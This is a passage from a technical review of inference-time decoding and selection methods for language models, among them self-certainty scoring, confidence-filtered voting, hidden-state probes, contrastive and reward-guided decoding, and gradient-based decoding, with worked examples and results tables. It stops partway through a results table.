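A response's log-probability depends only on the tokens that the decoder happened to pick. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that uses the whole distribution at every position. For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \ln\big(V\,p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

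This is the KL divergence KL(U ‖ p) between the uniform distribution U and the model's prediction p, averaged over positions. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities of some tokens approach zero. Kang and colleagues suggest that it tracks correctness because an early mistake lowers confidence in later steps, even when those steps contain no new error.

Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in this sum, and almost all of them are implausible at any given position. The score therefore depends mostly on how low the probabilities of the implausible tokens are, and much less on whether one token is clearly the most likely. With three tokens, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a self-certainty of 0.93. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002 give 1.44, even though the top two tokens are equally likely. A decoder that strongly optimized this score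 would favor contexts where few tokens are plausible, whether or not the answer is right.

Kang and colleagues optimized self-certainty less strongly, by using it to choose among finished responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmarks in the table are GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and CRUXEval-O (predicting what a Python program outputs). The last column gives results for a vote in which the response ranked $r$-th of $n$ by self-certainty casts $(n - r + 1)^{1.2}$ votes for its answer.

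| Benchmark, 64 samples | First valid answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.08% | 88.90% | 90.99% | 90.95% |
| MATH | 49.09% | 56.70% | 63.40% | 64.10% |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.93% | 45.83% | 50.42% | 50.85% |

Picking the most self-certain response clearly beats taking the first valid one but does clearly worse than a majority vote. It also gains less from extra samples. Going from 8 to 64 samples on MATH added 2.1 points for self-certainty and 4.8 for the majority vote. Adding confidence to the vote improved it by less than a point. The case for self-certainty is stronger in tasks such as writing code, where no two responses match and a majority vote is impossible. There it beat greedy decoding with both Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

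Reward models take more compute, since an effective one often needs about as many parameters as the generating model. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-trained reward models beat majority voting. They would probably also beat self-certainty on questions with a single right answer.

Of the confidence measures tested, self-certainty worked best for selecting among sampled responses. On LiveBench-Math, a set of newer problems, it was the only measure whose results kept improving up to 64 samples, while results with the others leveled off or declined after 16. Self-certainty gave low scores to responses that never reached an answer, often because they had fallen into repetition, whereas average log-probability gave them high scores.

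Even so, a small change in how a decoder uses self-certainty makes it a bad objective. Kang and colleagues averaged the self-certainty of all responses that gave the same answer, then returned the answer with the highest average. On MATH this was right 46.92% of the time with 8 samples and only 32.94% with 64, far below the accuracy of a single valid response. The average for a common answer settles near the middle of the range, whereas an answer that appears only once keeps whatever score its single response received. Drawing more samples produces more of these one-off answers, and the decoder returns the one with the highest score.

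### Filtering by confidence, and confident mistakes

Fu, Wang and colleagues (*Deep Think with Confidence*, 2025) use confidence to choose which responses to count in a vote on the answer. They measure confidence at each position as the negative average log-probability of the $k$ most likely tokens, which is high when one token has most of the probability. Averaging over a long response can hide a stretch of low confidence, so they score only part of the response, such as the last 2,048 tokens or the least confident windows. They then keep the most confident 10% or 90% of the responses and weight each vote by confidence.

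These are their results with 512 responses per question, using confidence in the final tokens. AIME and HMMT are high-school mathematics contests.

| Model and contest | Majority vote | Keep top 90% | Keep top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
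| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The aggressive filter produces both the largest gains and the largest loss. Fu and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong. Keeping the most confident 10% leaves about 51 responses in the vote, so a wrong answer shared by only a fifth of all responses can still win if those responses make up most of the 51. The HMMT set has 30 problems, so GPT-OSS-120B's four-point drop is roughly one problem and DeepSeek-8B's gain is about four.

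Confidence is more dependable for saving computation. One variant stops generating a response as soon as its confidence falls below a threshold, and stops sampling new responses once the votes largely agree. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, it generated 84.7% fewer tokens than a full majority vote and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the full vote.

The accuracy gains may also need a very large pool of responses. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) repeated the comparison with 128 responses per question. Confidence weighting changed the majority vote only slightly, and the 10% filter, which kept about 13 responses, did worse than in the original tests. The paper attributes this to the smaller pool and doesn't treat it as evidence against the idea.

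In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used short puzzles to test whether Qwen3-4B expresses certainty without grounds. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box and isn't in the white one, so nobody can know whether it is in the blue one. Across 300 such puzzles, the model answered with unwarranted certainty 14% of the time when it could choose its own wording, 27% when it could say "I don't know," and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. In the wrong ratings, it gave the top score an average probability of 95%, so a signal computed from its token probabilities would have been just as misleading. The experiment used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and other studies have found less overconfidence in larger models and in models that reason first.

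### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the text from the model's hidden state. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{unsupported} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

Engineers leave the language model unchanged and fit only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, using labeled examples such as claims that a fact-checker has marked as supported or unsupported. Probes can work well because hidden states often contain information about a claim's accuracy that is missing from the model's answer.

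A linear probe responds to only one direction in hidden-state space. Anything that moves $h$ far enough in the direction opposite $w$ makes a claim look supported, including wording that merely accompanied true claims in the labeled data. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue that a simple probe is still safer than a full reward model because it has fewer ways to fit limited data wrongly. Its simplicity limits what the probe can learn, but a decoder that compares hundreds of responses can still find its remaining errors.

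Prasad and colleagues built a system that finds and repairs false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Its probes are slightly more complex than linear ones because they use attention to weigh the hidden states of several tokens. One probe locates factual claims, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the model reconsiders it and may maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, provided the labels for all four probes, using web search to check the claims.

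To select a repair, the system samples many attempts, takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, and returns the highest-scoring attempt of that type. The success rate kept rising up to 256 samples, where it was nearly 15 points higher than when the same procedure used Gemma's own ratings of its repairs from 1 to 10. With 32 samples and a model also trained on the probe scores, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. Much of that reduction came from leaving the repairs in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of its answer.

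These results show no sign of overoptimization, but the experiment could have missed it. The evaluation used the same grader, prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels. If the probes had learned some of the grader's mistakes, repairs that exploited those mistakes would have counted as successes. Prasad and colleagues audited many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

The detecting probe also did worse in use than in validation. On held-out data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 94% of the time. In the finished system, it read the trained model's hidden states and relied on the first probe to locate the claims, and it caught only 56% to 61% of the false ones.

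### Redrawing until the probe is satisfied

A simpler system would discard any flagged answer and draw another. Suppose its probe misses 20% of unsupported answers and never flags a good one. On some prompts, perhaps about a person who doesn't exist, every answer is unsupported. On others, half of the answers are good. The system either draws once and withholds the answer if it is flagged, or draws up to 20 times until an answer passes.

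| Prompt | Draws allowed | Returns a good answer | Returns a bad answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer unsupported | 1 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Every answer unsupported | 20 | 0% | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Half the answers good | 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Half the answers good | 20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | almost never |

On the first kind of prompt, the probe catches all 20 draws with a probability of only $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%, so with redrawing, a probe that blocks four bad answers in five almost always lets one through. On the second kind, the probe still helps. Redrawing raises the share of bad answers from 10% to 16.7%, but it also raises the share of good ones from 50% to 83.3%, and without the probe half of the answers would be bad.

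The 98.8% figure assumes that the probe's misses are independent across draws. If the probe instead misses the same false belief however the model words it, the rate stays at 20% no matter how many times the model redraws. Real probes probably fall in between. A weaker probe fails sooner. With independent misses, one that caught 56% of bad answers would let a bad answer through within five draws 94% of the time.

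Once the system redraws, nearly every prompt ends in a pass, so a pass no longer helps to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The number of rejections still helps, because ten in a row occur 11% of the time when every answer is bad but only about 0.01% of the time when half are good. An operator could therefore cap the number of draws and treat a long run of rejections as a reason to withhold the answer.

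Running the same probe again on the returned answer would add nothing, since that answer has already passed. Once a decoder selects with a signal, that signal is no longer an independent check on the result. A second detector that also misses 20% of bad answers, but independently of the first, would cut the 98.8% to about 20% if the system applies it once at the end and doesn't draw another answer when it flags one. Another internal signal from the same model may not be independent enough. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training signals, warns that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

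## Adding a signal at every token: contrastive and guided decoding

Adding a signal to the logits at every token steers the answer while the model is writing it, whereas a decoder that selects among finished answers can only return one the model has already written. In contrastive decoding, the signal comes from comparing the model with a weaker one, and in guided decoding it comes from a classifier or reward model. Each token is chosen based on the tokens before it, so a mistake in the signal at one token can affect all the later ones.

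### Subtracting a weaker model

Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs two models on the same prefix. The expert is the reference model, and the amateur is a weaker model, usually a smaller one from the same family. Faults such as repetition tend to be worse in the amateur, so the decoder favors tokens that the expert rates much more highly than the amateur does. The score of token $v$ is

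$$\ln p_E(v) - a \ln p_A(v)$$

where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the two models' probabilities and $a$ is the amateur's weight. With $a = 1$, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between them.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Bland | 0.395 | 0.7995 | 0.49 |
| Junk | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10.0 |

The contrast demotes the bland token, as intended, but the junk token has the highest ratio and is selected. Both models give it a very low probability, and the amateur's happens to be ten times lower than the expert's. Tao, Hu and colleagues point out in *EpiCoDe* (2025) that an extremely low amateur score for a wrong token makes the contrast excessively large.

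The usual remedy is a plausibility cutoff, which allows only tokens that satisfy

$$p_E(v) \ge \beta \max_u p_E(u)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a token in the example needs a probability of at least 0.06 under the expert. This removes the junk token, leaving the good one with the highest score. The cutoff rises with the probability of the expert's top token. When that probability is above 10/11, or about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of it, so the decoder has only one choice and the contrast makes no difference.

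Newer methods usually write the score as $(1 + w)\ln p_E(v) - w \ln p_A(v)$. This is the KL-penalized formula with the log ratio as its signal, so it multiplies the expert's probability by the ratio raised to the power $w$. Dividing by $1 + w$ gives the first formula with $a = w/(1 + w)$. The plain ratio score, where $a = 1$, is therefore the limit of infinite optimization strength, and only the cutoff keeps the decoder near the reference model. Without a cutoff, sampling in the example returns the junk token 0.5% of the time at $w = 0$, 2.4% at $w = 1$ and 51% at $w = 4$.

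### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer a more specific account of why the subtraction works. Models from one family learn from the same text and differ mainly in size. If a token's logit rises from the amateur to the expert, it would probably rise further in a larger model. Suppose that every logit is a linear function of the logarithm of model size. The contrastive score is then exactly the logit of a hypothetical model whose size $s_H$ satisfies

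$$\ln s_H = \ln s_E + w\,(\ln s_E - \ln s_A)$$

With a 70-million-parameter amateur and a 6.9-billion-parameter expert, both from the open Pythia family, the imitated model would have about 22 billion parameters at $w = 0.25$, 680 billion at $w = 1$, and 67 trillion at $w = 2$. A straight line fitted to two points is unlikely to be accurate so far beyond them.

The theory also suggests why the two models should come from the same family. If the amateur learned from different text and mentions one politician more often than the expert does, the contrast reverses that bias and the decoder mentions a rival too often.

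It also predicts a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness." In their example, a question's clues clearly point to bees. Even a tiny model gets this right, but only the expert gives substantial probability to "invertebrates," another possible answer. Suppose the logit for "bees" goes from 8 in the amateur to 9 in the expert, while the logit for "invertebrates" goes from 2 to 7. The expert then gives "bees" about seven times the probability of "invertebrates." Extrapolating with $w = 1$ gives 10 for "bees" and 12 for "invertebrates," so the vaguer answer becomes about seven times as likely as the obvious one. A cutoff of one tenth doesn't remove "invertebrates," because the expert gives it 13.5% of the probability of "bees."

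Their repair, Asymptotic Probability Decoding, extrapolates probabilities instead of logits and uses the family's middle-sized models as extra points. For each token it fits a curve that levels off:

$$\hat{p}(s) = p_\infty + A\,e^{-b(s - d)}$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of model size, $p_\infty$ is the predicted probability in an infinitely large model, and $A$, $b$ and $d$ set the curve's shape. For a token whose probability rises with size, the method fits the curve to one minus the probability. Running the whole family of models at every token would take too much computation, so Chang and colleagues fine-tune the amateur to make the ordinary contrastive formula yield $p_\infty$. Decoding then takes no more computation than before.

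With the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as expert, the repaired method predicted the text of two benchmarks, LAMBADA and CommonsenseQA, about as well as or better than the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. It also beat ordinary contrastive decoding by a large margin. Both benchmarks contain many easy questions, and according to the theory, ordinary contrastive decoding should fail on those.

### When the two models' mistakes don't match

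Tao and colleagues analyze the contrast in terms of errors. Let $e_E$ and $e_A$ be the errors in the two models' logits, relative to an ideal model. The contrastive score has the error

$$(1 + w)\,e_E - w\,e_A$$

If the amateur's error is $k$ times the expert's, this equals $(1 - w(k - 1))\,e_E$. For $k = 2$, a contrast with $w = 0.5$ halves the expert's error, and $w = 1$ removes it. At $w = 3$ the error is twice its original size with the opposite sign, so too strong a contrast can increase the error even in this ideal case.

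If the errors are independent, subtracting the amateur only adds noise. With $k = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, the typical error grows by 80%. A weak contrast reduces the typical error only if the correlation between the two models' errors exceeds $1/k$, so if the amateur is twice as error-prone as the expert ($k = 2$), the correlation must exceed 0.5.

This led Tao and colleagues to contrast versions of one model. They fine-tuned a model, then created the expert by pushing its weights further in the direction that training had moved them. The fine-tuned model served as the amateur. With DeepSeek-7B-Chat, average accuracy on law, mathematics and logic tasks was 49.76% after fine-tuning and 50.48% after the further change to the weights. Adding the contrast raised it by only another 0.3 points, to 50.79%.

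### Contrasting passes through a looped model

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, get both the expert and the amateur from a single network. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. The state after the first pass already yields a prediction, though a worse one. Their method, LoopCD, uses the first pass as the amateur and the last as the expert. For models that loop all their layers, such as the Ouro family, LoopCD adds only 1% to 2% to the computation.

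On a question about which disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest, Ouro-1.4B scored "an earthquake" slightly higher than "a tornado." The score for "a tornado" had risen much more between the first and last passes, so contrasting the two passes ranked it first.

A fixed strength applies the same $w$ everywhere. An adaptive version multiplies a maximum strength by $1 - (p_1 - p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two highest token probabilities. It pushes hard when the top two tokens are nearly tied and hardly at all when one dominates. These are some of the results for single answers:

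| Model and benchmark | No contrast | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 61.88% | 70.62% | 73.33% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 64.05% | 66.66% | 67.29% |
| Ouro-2.6B, HumanEval | 75.61% | 77.44% | 79.88% |
| Ouro-2.6B, GSM8K | 81.27% | 82.34% | 80.44% |
| Looped-Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 64.79% | 61.88% | 61.04% |

The largest gain is on a contest with only 30 problems, though with 16 samples for each. Looped-Qwen3, an ordinary model that repeats some of its middle layers without retraining, got worse on the same contest. The HumanEval comparison uses greedy decoding, which temperature doesn't affect, so that gain must come from changing how the tokens are ranked. The contest results are harder to interpret because they come from sampling, and the contrast also sharpens the distribution, as a lower temperature would.

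The best contrast strength $w$ depends on the task. When the model scores the options of a multiple-choice question, accuracy peaks near $w = 0.5$ and stays above the baseline over a wide range. When it generates an answer greedily, the useful range is about 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.8, Ouro-1.4B lost 8 points on GSM8K and 10 on HumanEval, and at 1.0 it lost 20 and 22. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to compounding. A distorted probability affects only one term of the total when the model scores fixed text, but during generation it can change the chosen token, which then becomes part of the prefix for later tokens. If the contrast spoiled one token in a thousand, about a quarter of 300-token answers would contain a spoiled token.

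The narrow range doesn't apply to all generation. The sampled mathematics runs used fixed strengths of 0.4 to 0.5, and both Ouro-Thinking models improved at 0.5.

Even in scoring, strengthening the contrast eventually changes more answers but improves accuracy less. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the contrast at strength 0.5 changed 6.6% of Ouro-1.4B's answers and raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the fifth of questions where the model was least confident. At 1.0, it changed 9.0% of answers, but the gain on those least-confident questions fell to 3.9 points.

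### Gains that a simpler decoder can match

Contrastive decoding became popular for models that describe images. These models often mention objects that aren't there. In visual contrastive decoding, the amateur is the same model given a copy of the image with noise added. The noise is meant to make the amateur's predictions depend on what typical scenes contain, so subtracting its logits should remove that influence. Self-introspective decoding instead gives the amateur only the least informative parts of the image.

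Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the reported improvements are spurious. The main evidence came from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" where half the correct answers are "yes." They tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, with greedy decoding on two POPE subsets.

| Decoder | COCO accuracy | COCO "yes" answers | GQA accuracy | GQA "yes" answers |
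|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Visual contrast | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Self-introspective | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |

Both contrasts made the model say "yes" more often. Accuracy rose on the COCO subset, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and fell on the GQA subset, where it already said "yes" too often. The noisy images had made the amateur answer "no" to most questions rather than imagine objects, and subtracting a "no" pushes the result toward "yes." Yin and colleagues then tried a rule that keeps the model's own answer unless the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close, in which case it answers "yes." This rule does nothing to correct imagined objects, yet it reached 89.6% on the COCO subset, more than either contrast.

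Other reported gains were measured against random sampling, where the plausibility cutoff alone can raise accuracy. In one example the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. A cutoff of one tenth removes "yes," so sampling becomes greedy decoding and always gives the right answer. On one GQA subset, the cutoff alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while the full visual method reached 86.6%. On a harder subset, the cutoff raised it from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. The cutoff therefore accounted for more than half of the gain on the first subset and nearly all of it on the second.

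*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to longer descriptions. Its table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image, with the cutoff set at one tenth.

| Decoder | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
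| Visual contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cutoff without contrast | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. Replacing the visual contrast with random numbers of similar size lowered LLaVA's rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, also found that greedy decoding beat the visual method when they ran that method's original code as a baseline for their own. The visual method produced such captions 54.2% of the time, against 48.9% for greedy decoding.

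Bendre and colleagues trained probes on the amateur's hidden states, and the probes could still predict fairly well whether the object was present. Both sides of the subtraction contain that information, so much of it cancels.

But their claim that the contrast carries no signal about hallucination is too strong for the self-introspective method. They count how often each contrast raises the logits of imagined objects, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so the relevant comparison is between real and imagined objects. By their own measurements, the self-introspective method raises the logits of real objects more on average in all three models, while the visual method raises those of imagined objects more. The self-introspective method therefore does carry a signal, but one too weak to beat greedy decoding. These results don't rule out contrasts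 between text models, but they show that tests of any contrast need greedy decoding and random noise as baselines.

### Guiding with a classifier or a reward model

Guided decoding asks a separate network which tokens lead to the kind of text that the user wants. Suppose the wanted property is politeness. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token in polite text is

$$p(v \mid \text{prefix, polite}) \propto p(v \mid \text{prefix})\; p(\text{polite} \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

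The second factor is the chance that the finished text will be polite if the model continues with $v$. If the reference model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a classifier estimates the chances of a polite text at 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.14 and 0.27. After normalizing, the second token's probability rises from 30% to 66%. The decoder can do this by adding the logarithm of the classifier's output to each token's logit, and it can multiply that logarithm by a weight to strengthen the classifier's influence.

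Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) works this way, with a classifier that predicts a property of the future text from the prefix. DExperts, from the same year, takes the logits of a model trained on wanted text, subtracts those of a model trained on unwanted text, and adds the difference to the base model's logits. In 2024, ARGS used a reward model instead of a classifier, and Controlled Decoding used a network trained to predict the finished text's reward from the prefix.

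### Scoring an unfinished answer

A reward model is trained on complete responses, and this training does not teach it to score partial ones. Mañas and colleagues point out that its score also depends on how well-formed the text is. A prefix that stops mid-word can therefore score below a worse one that stops at a natural break.

What the decoder needs is a forecast. A value function estimates the average reward of the responses that the reference model would write from a given prefix:

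$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(y) \mid y \text{ continues the prefix}\,\right]$$

To train a value function, engineers let the model complete many prefixes, score the finished responses with the reward model, and fit a network that predicts the score from the prefix. Suppose the reward model gives a blunt opening 0.2 and a polished opening 0.6, but the blunt opening usually leads to a finished response that scores 0.8, and the polished one to a response that scores 0.5. Ranking the openings by their reward model scores would put the polished one first, while an accurate value function would rank the blunt one higher.

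A value function inherits the reward model's errors and adds its own. It also averages the score over completions, whereas the exact correction for the tilted distribution averages $\exp(w \times \text{score})$. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Both have a value of 0.5, but with $w = 2$ the exact factors are 2.7 and 4.2, so the tilted distribution favors the second prefix. The two methods agree closely only when $w$ is small.

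*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) reports baseline results that bear on the prefix problem. Three of the baselines use the same kind of reward model, trained on the same data, but apply it at different points. ARGS scores the text after each candidate token, while DeAL scores it after the model has written eight more tokens. Best-of-n scores complete responses, here four per prompt. A language-model judge rated each method's final responses from 1 to 5.

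| When the reward model scores the text | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| After one candidate token (ARGS) | 3.19 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| After eight more tokens (DeAL) | 3.37 | 3.88 | 4.02 |
| After the whole response (best of four) | 3.60 | 3.92 | 4.04 |

Ratings improved in all three models as the reward model was given more of the response, and with Qwen, scoring after every token was worse than no guidance. The differences on the Llama models are only a few hundredths of a point, and the methods search in different ways, so the table supports the explanation but doesn't isolate it from other causes. DeAL also took about 17 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

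Mañas and colleagues score text only at the ends of sentences, so they never score a prefix that breaks off mid-sentence. For each new sentence of an image caption, their system samples 30 candidates and keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of two rewards. One reward model penalizes mentions of objects that aren't in the image, and the other estimates how many of the objects in the image the caption mentions.

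| Share of weight on avoiding imagined objects | Captions with an imagined object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no guidance | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| 100% | 18.2% | 76.0% |
| 25% | 32.6% | 81.6% |
| 0% | 73.4% | 85.2% |

With all the weight on the reward for mentioning real objects, the decoder mentioned a few more of them but also far more objects that weren't there, because that reward doesn't penalize incorrect mentions. Putting a quarter of the weight on the other reward was enough to beat greedy decoding on both measures.

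### A guided decoder for system prompts

Kim and colleagues' own method trains a scorer for single tokens to make a model follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives before the conversation starts. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small network, the reward head, which scores every possible next token by comparing the hidden states of the conversation so far with those of the system prompt.

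The head is trained on about 65,000 pairs of responses, in which one response follows the system prompt better than the other. The rejected response is usually a reasonable answer written for a different system prompt, so the head can't succeed just by recognizing good writing. The reward of a response is the average of its token scores, and the head learns to give the better response a higher average. It therefore learns to score each token without a separate label for each prefix.

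At every step, the decoder takes the ten most probable tokens and picks the one that maximizes

$$\ell(v) + \lambda_r\, r(v) + \lambda_c\,\big(\ell(v) - \ell_0(v)\big)$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the model's logit, $r(v)$ is the head's score, and $\ell_0(v)$ is the logit when a neutral prompt replaces the system prompt. The last term is a contrast within one model, and it favors tokens that the system prompt made more likely. Kim and colleagues chose $\lambda_r = 0.05$ and $\lambda_c = 2$ on a fifth of the test prompts.

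On Multifaceted-Bench, which has 921 prompts with detailed system prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average rating rose from 3.25 to 3.95. The head alone raised it to 3.43, and the contrast alone raised it to 3.68. The full method takes 2.2 times as long per token, mostly because the contrast runs the model a second time. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses obey explicit rules, the same model's accuracy rose from 31.5% to 41.2%. GenARM, an earlier guided decoder, reached 41.0%.

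Some of the improvement in the ratings has little to do with following the particular system prompt. Kim and colleagues also graded each response using criteria written for the same question but other system prompts. Guided responses still scored 3.58, against 3.12 for unguided ones, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. The different sets of criteria may overlap, but the head has probably also learned what raises judges' ratings in general.

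The paper also measures what happens as the reward weight grows, with the contrast held at $\lambda_c = 2$. These are ratings for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the prompts not used for tuning:

| Reward weight $\lambda_r$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.90 | 3.60 | 2.15 | 1.42 |

The rating peaks near 0.05 and then falls almost to the bottom of the scale, far below the unguided model's rating. The contrast has a gentler peak, with ratings of 3.88, 3.96 and 3.89 at $\lambda_c$ of 1, 2 and 3. Both curves have the shape of overoptimization, but they track only the judge's rating, so they don't confirm that the head's own score kept rising while quality fell.

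The collapse happened even though the decoder could choose only from the model's ten most probable tokens. That limit still allows very unlikely tokens. When the model gives one token a probability of 99.9%, the other nine remain available, and a large enough reward can make the decoder choose any of them. A cutoff relative to the top token's probability, as in contrastive decoding, would remove all nine.

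## Taking gradient steps on the answer itself

The decoders so far use the signal only to score candidates, then compare the scores. But a reward model is a neural network, so a program can also compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the score fastest. Following the gradient could take fewer attempts than sampling to find a better answer, but also to find the reward model's errors.

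### Getting a gradient through a token

A reward model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. The gradient describes how tiny changes to that embedding would affect the reward, but every token's embedding must come from the table, and the nearest other entry is usually far away. A decoder therefore can't take a small step from one token toward another.

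One way around this is to use a soft token, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by the language model's probabilities. A small change in the probabilities then makes a small change in the reward model's input. But the reward model was trained only on real tokens, and the average may not resemble any of them. The straight-through estimator instead gives a real token to the reward model, which therefore scores real text. However, it computes the gradient at that token and applies it as if the input had been the average.

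Both errors show up in a vocabulary of two tokens whose embeddings are the numbers −1 and 1. Suppose the reward model computes $1 - e^2$ from an embedding $e$. Both tokens score 0, but an even mixture of them has embedding 0 and scores 1, which no real text can reach. The straight-through estimator takes the gradient at a real token. At the token with embedding 1, the slope is −2. Switching to the other token changes $e$ by −2, so the predicted gain is 4, but the true gain is 0. After the switch, the estimator predicts the same gain for switching back.

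*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) blends the two inputs. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the method uses mostly the soft version, which is then close to a real token. When the model is uncertain, the method uses mostly a sampled token. This avoids the worst soft inputs, but at maximum uncertainty, as in the even mixture above, the method is the same as the straight-through estimator and makes the same error.

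A third approach adjusts continuous vectors inside the language model, such as its hidden states, and lets the model produce text from them as usual. PPLM did this in 2020, using gradients from a classifier to change a frozen model's internal activations. Two methods from 2022, COLD and MuCoLa, represented a whole text as continuous vectors and updated them by gradient steps with added random noise. According to *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), optimizing a whole sequence this way is unstable and often produces broken text, which has limited its use for reasoning.

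### One token at a time with ∇-Reasoner

Wang and colleagues optimize a whole response but keep only its first token. Their decoder repeats five steps:

1. The language model writes a complete continuation of the prefix, and the decoder stores the logits at every position.
2. The decoder takes 20 gradient steps on those logits, using the straight-through estimator, to reduce a loss that combines reward and likelihood.
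3. It draws a new first token from the changed logits.
4. If that token differs from the original, the model writes a new continuation from it. The decoder keeps the new token only if the new response has a higher reward.
5. It adds the surviving token to the prefix and moves on to the next position.

The loss for a response $y$ is

$$L(y) = -\lambda\,r(y) - \ln p(y)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $p$ is the reference model's probability, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on the reward. Wang and colleagues include the likelihood term specifically to limit reward hacking. The loss equals $-\ln[p(y)\exp(\lambda r(y))]$, so its lowest point is the most probable response under the tilted distribution. The length of the continuation stays fixed during the gradient steps, so they can't collapse it into the very short outputs that likelihood favors.

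In one example, a man buys a house for \$80,000, spends \$50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The model first computed the new value as 80,000 × 1.5. The gradient steps changed the multiplication sign to a plus sign, and a later round changed 120,000 to 200,000, which led to the correct profit of \$70,000.

Running all five steps at every token would take hours per problem, so the decoder skips positions where the model is confident or the gradient is small, which removes 89% of the optimizations. It also reuses earlier continuations and reverts to ordinary decoding after eight of them. In the comparison below, best-of-n and majority voting each use eight samples. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. Wang and colleagues ran it on 35,000 training problems, and only for the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B. AMC is another mathematics contest.

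| Method | Base, MATH-500 | Base, AMC | Base, AIME 2025 | Instruct, MATH-500 | Instruct, AMC | Instruct, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.8% | 33.0% | 6.7% | 71.2% | 43.0% | 7.5% |
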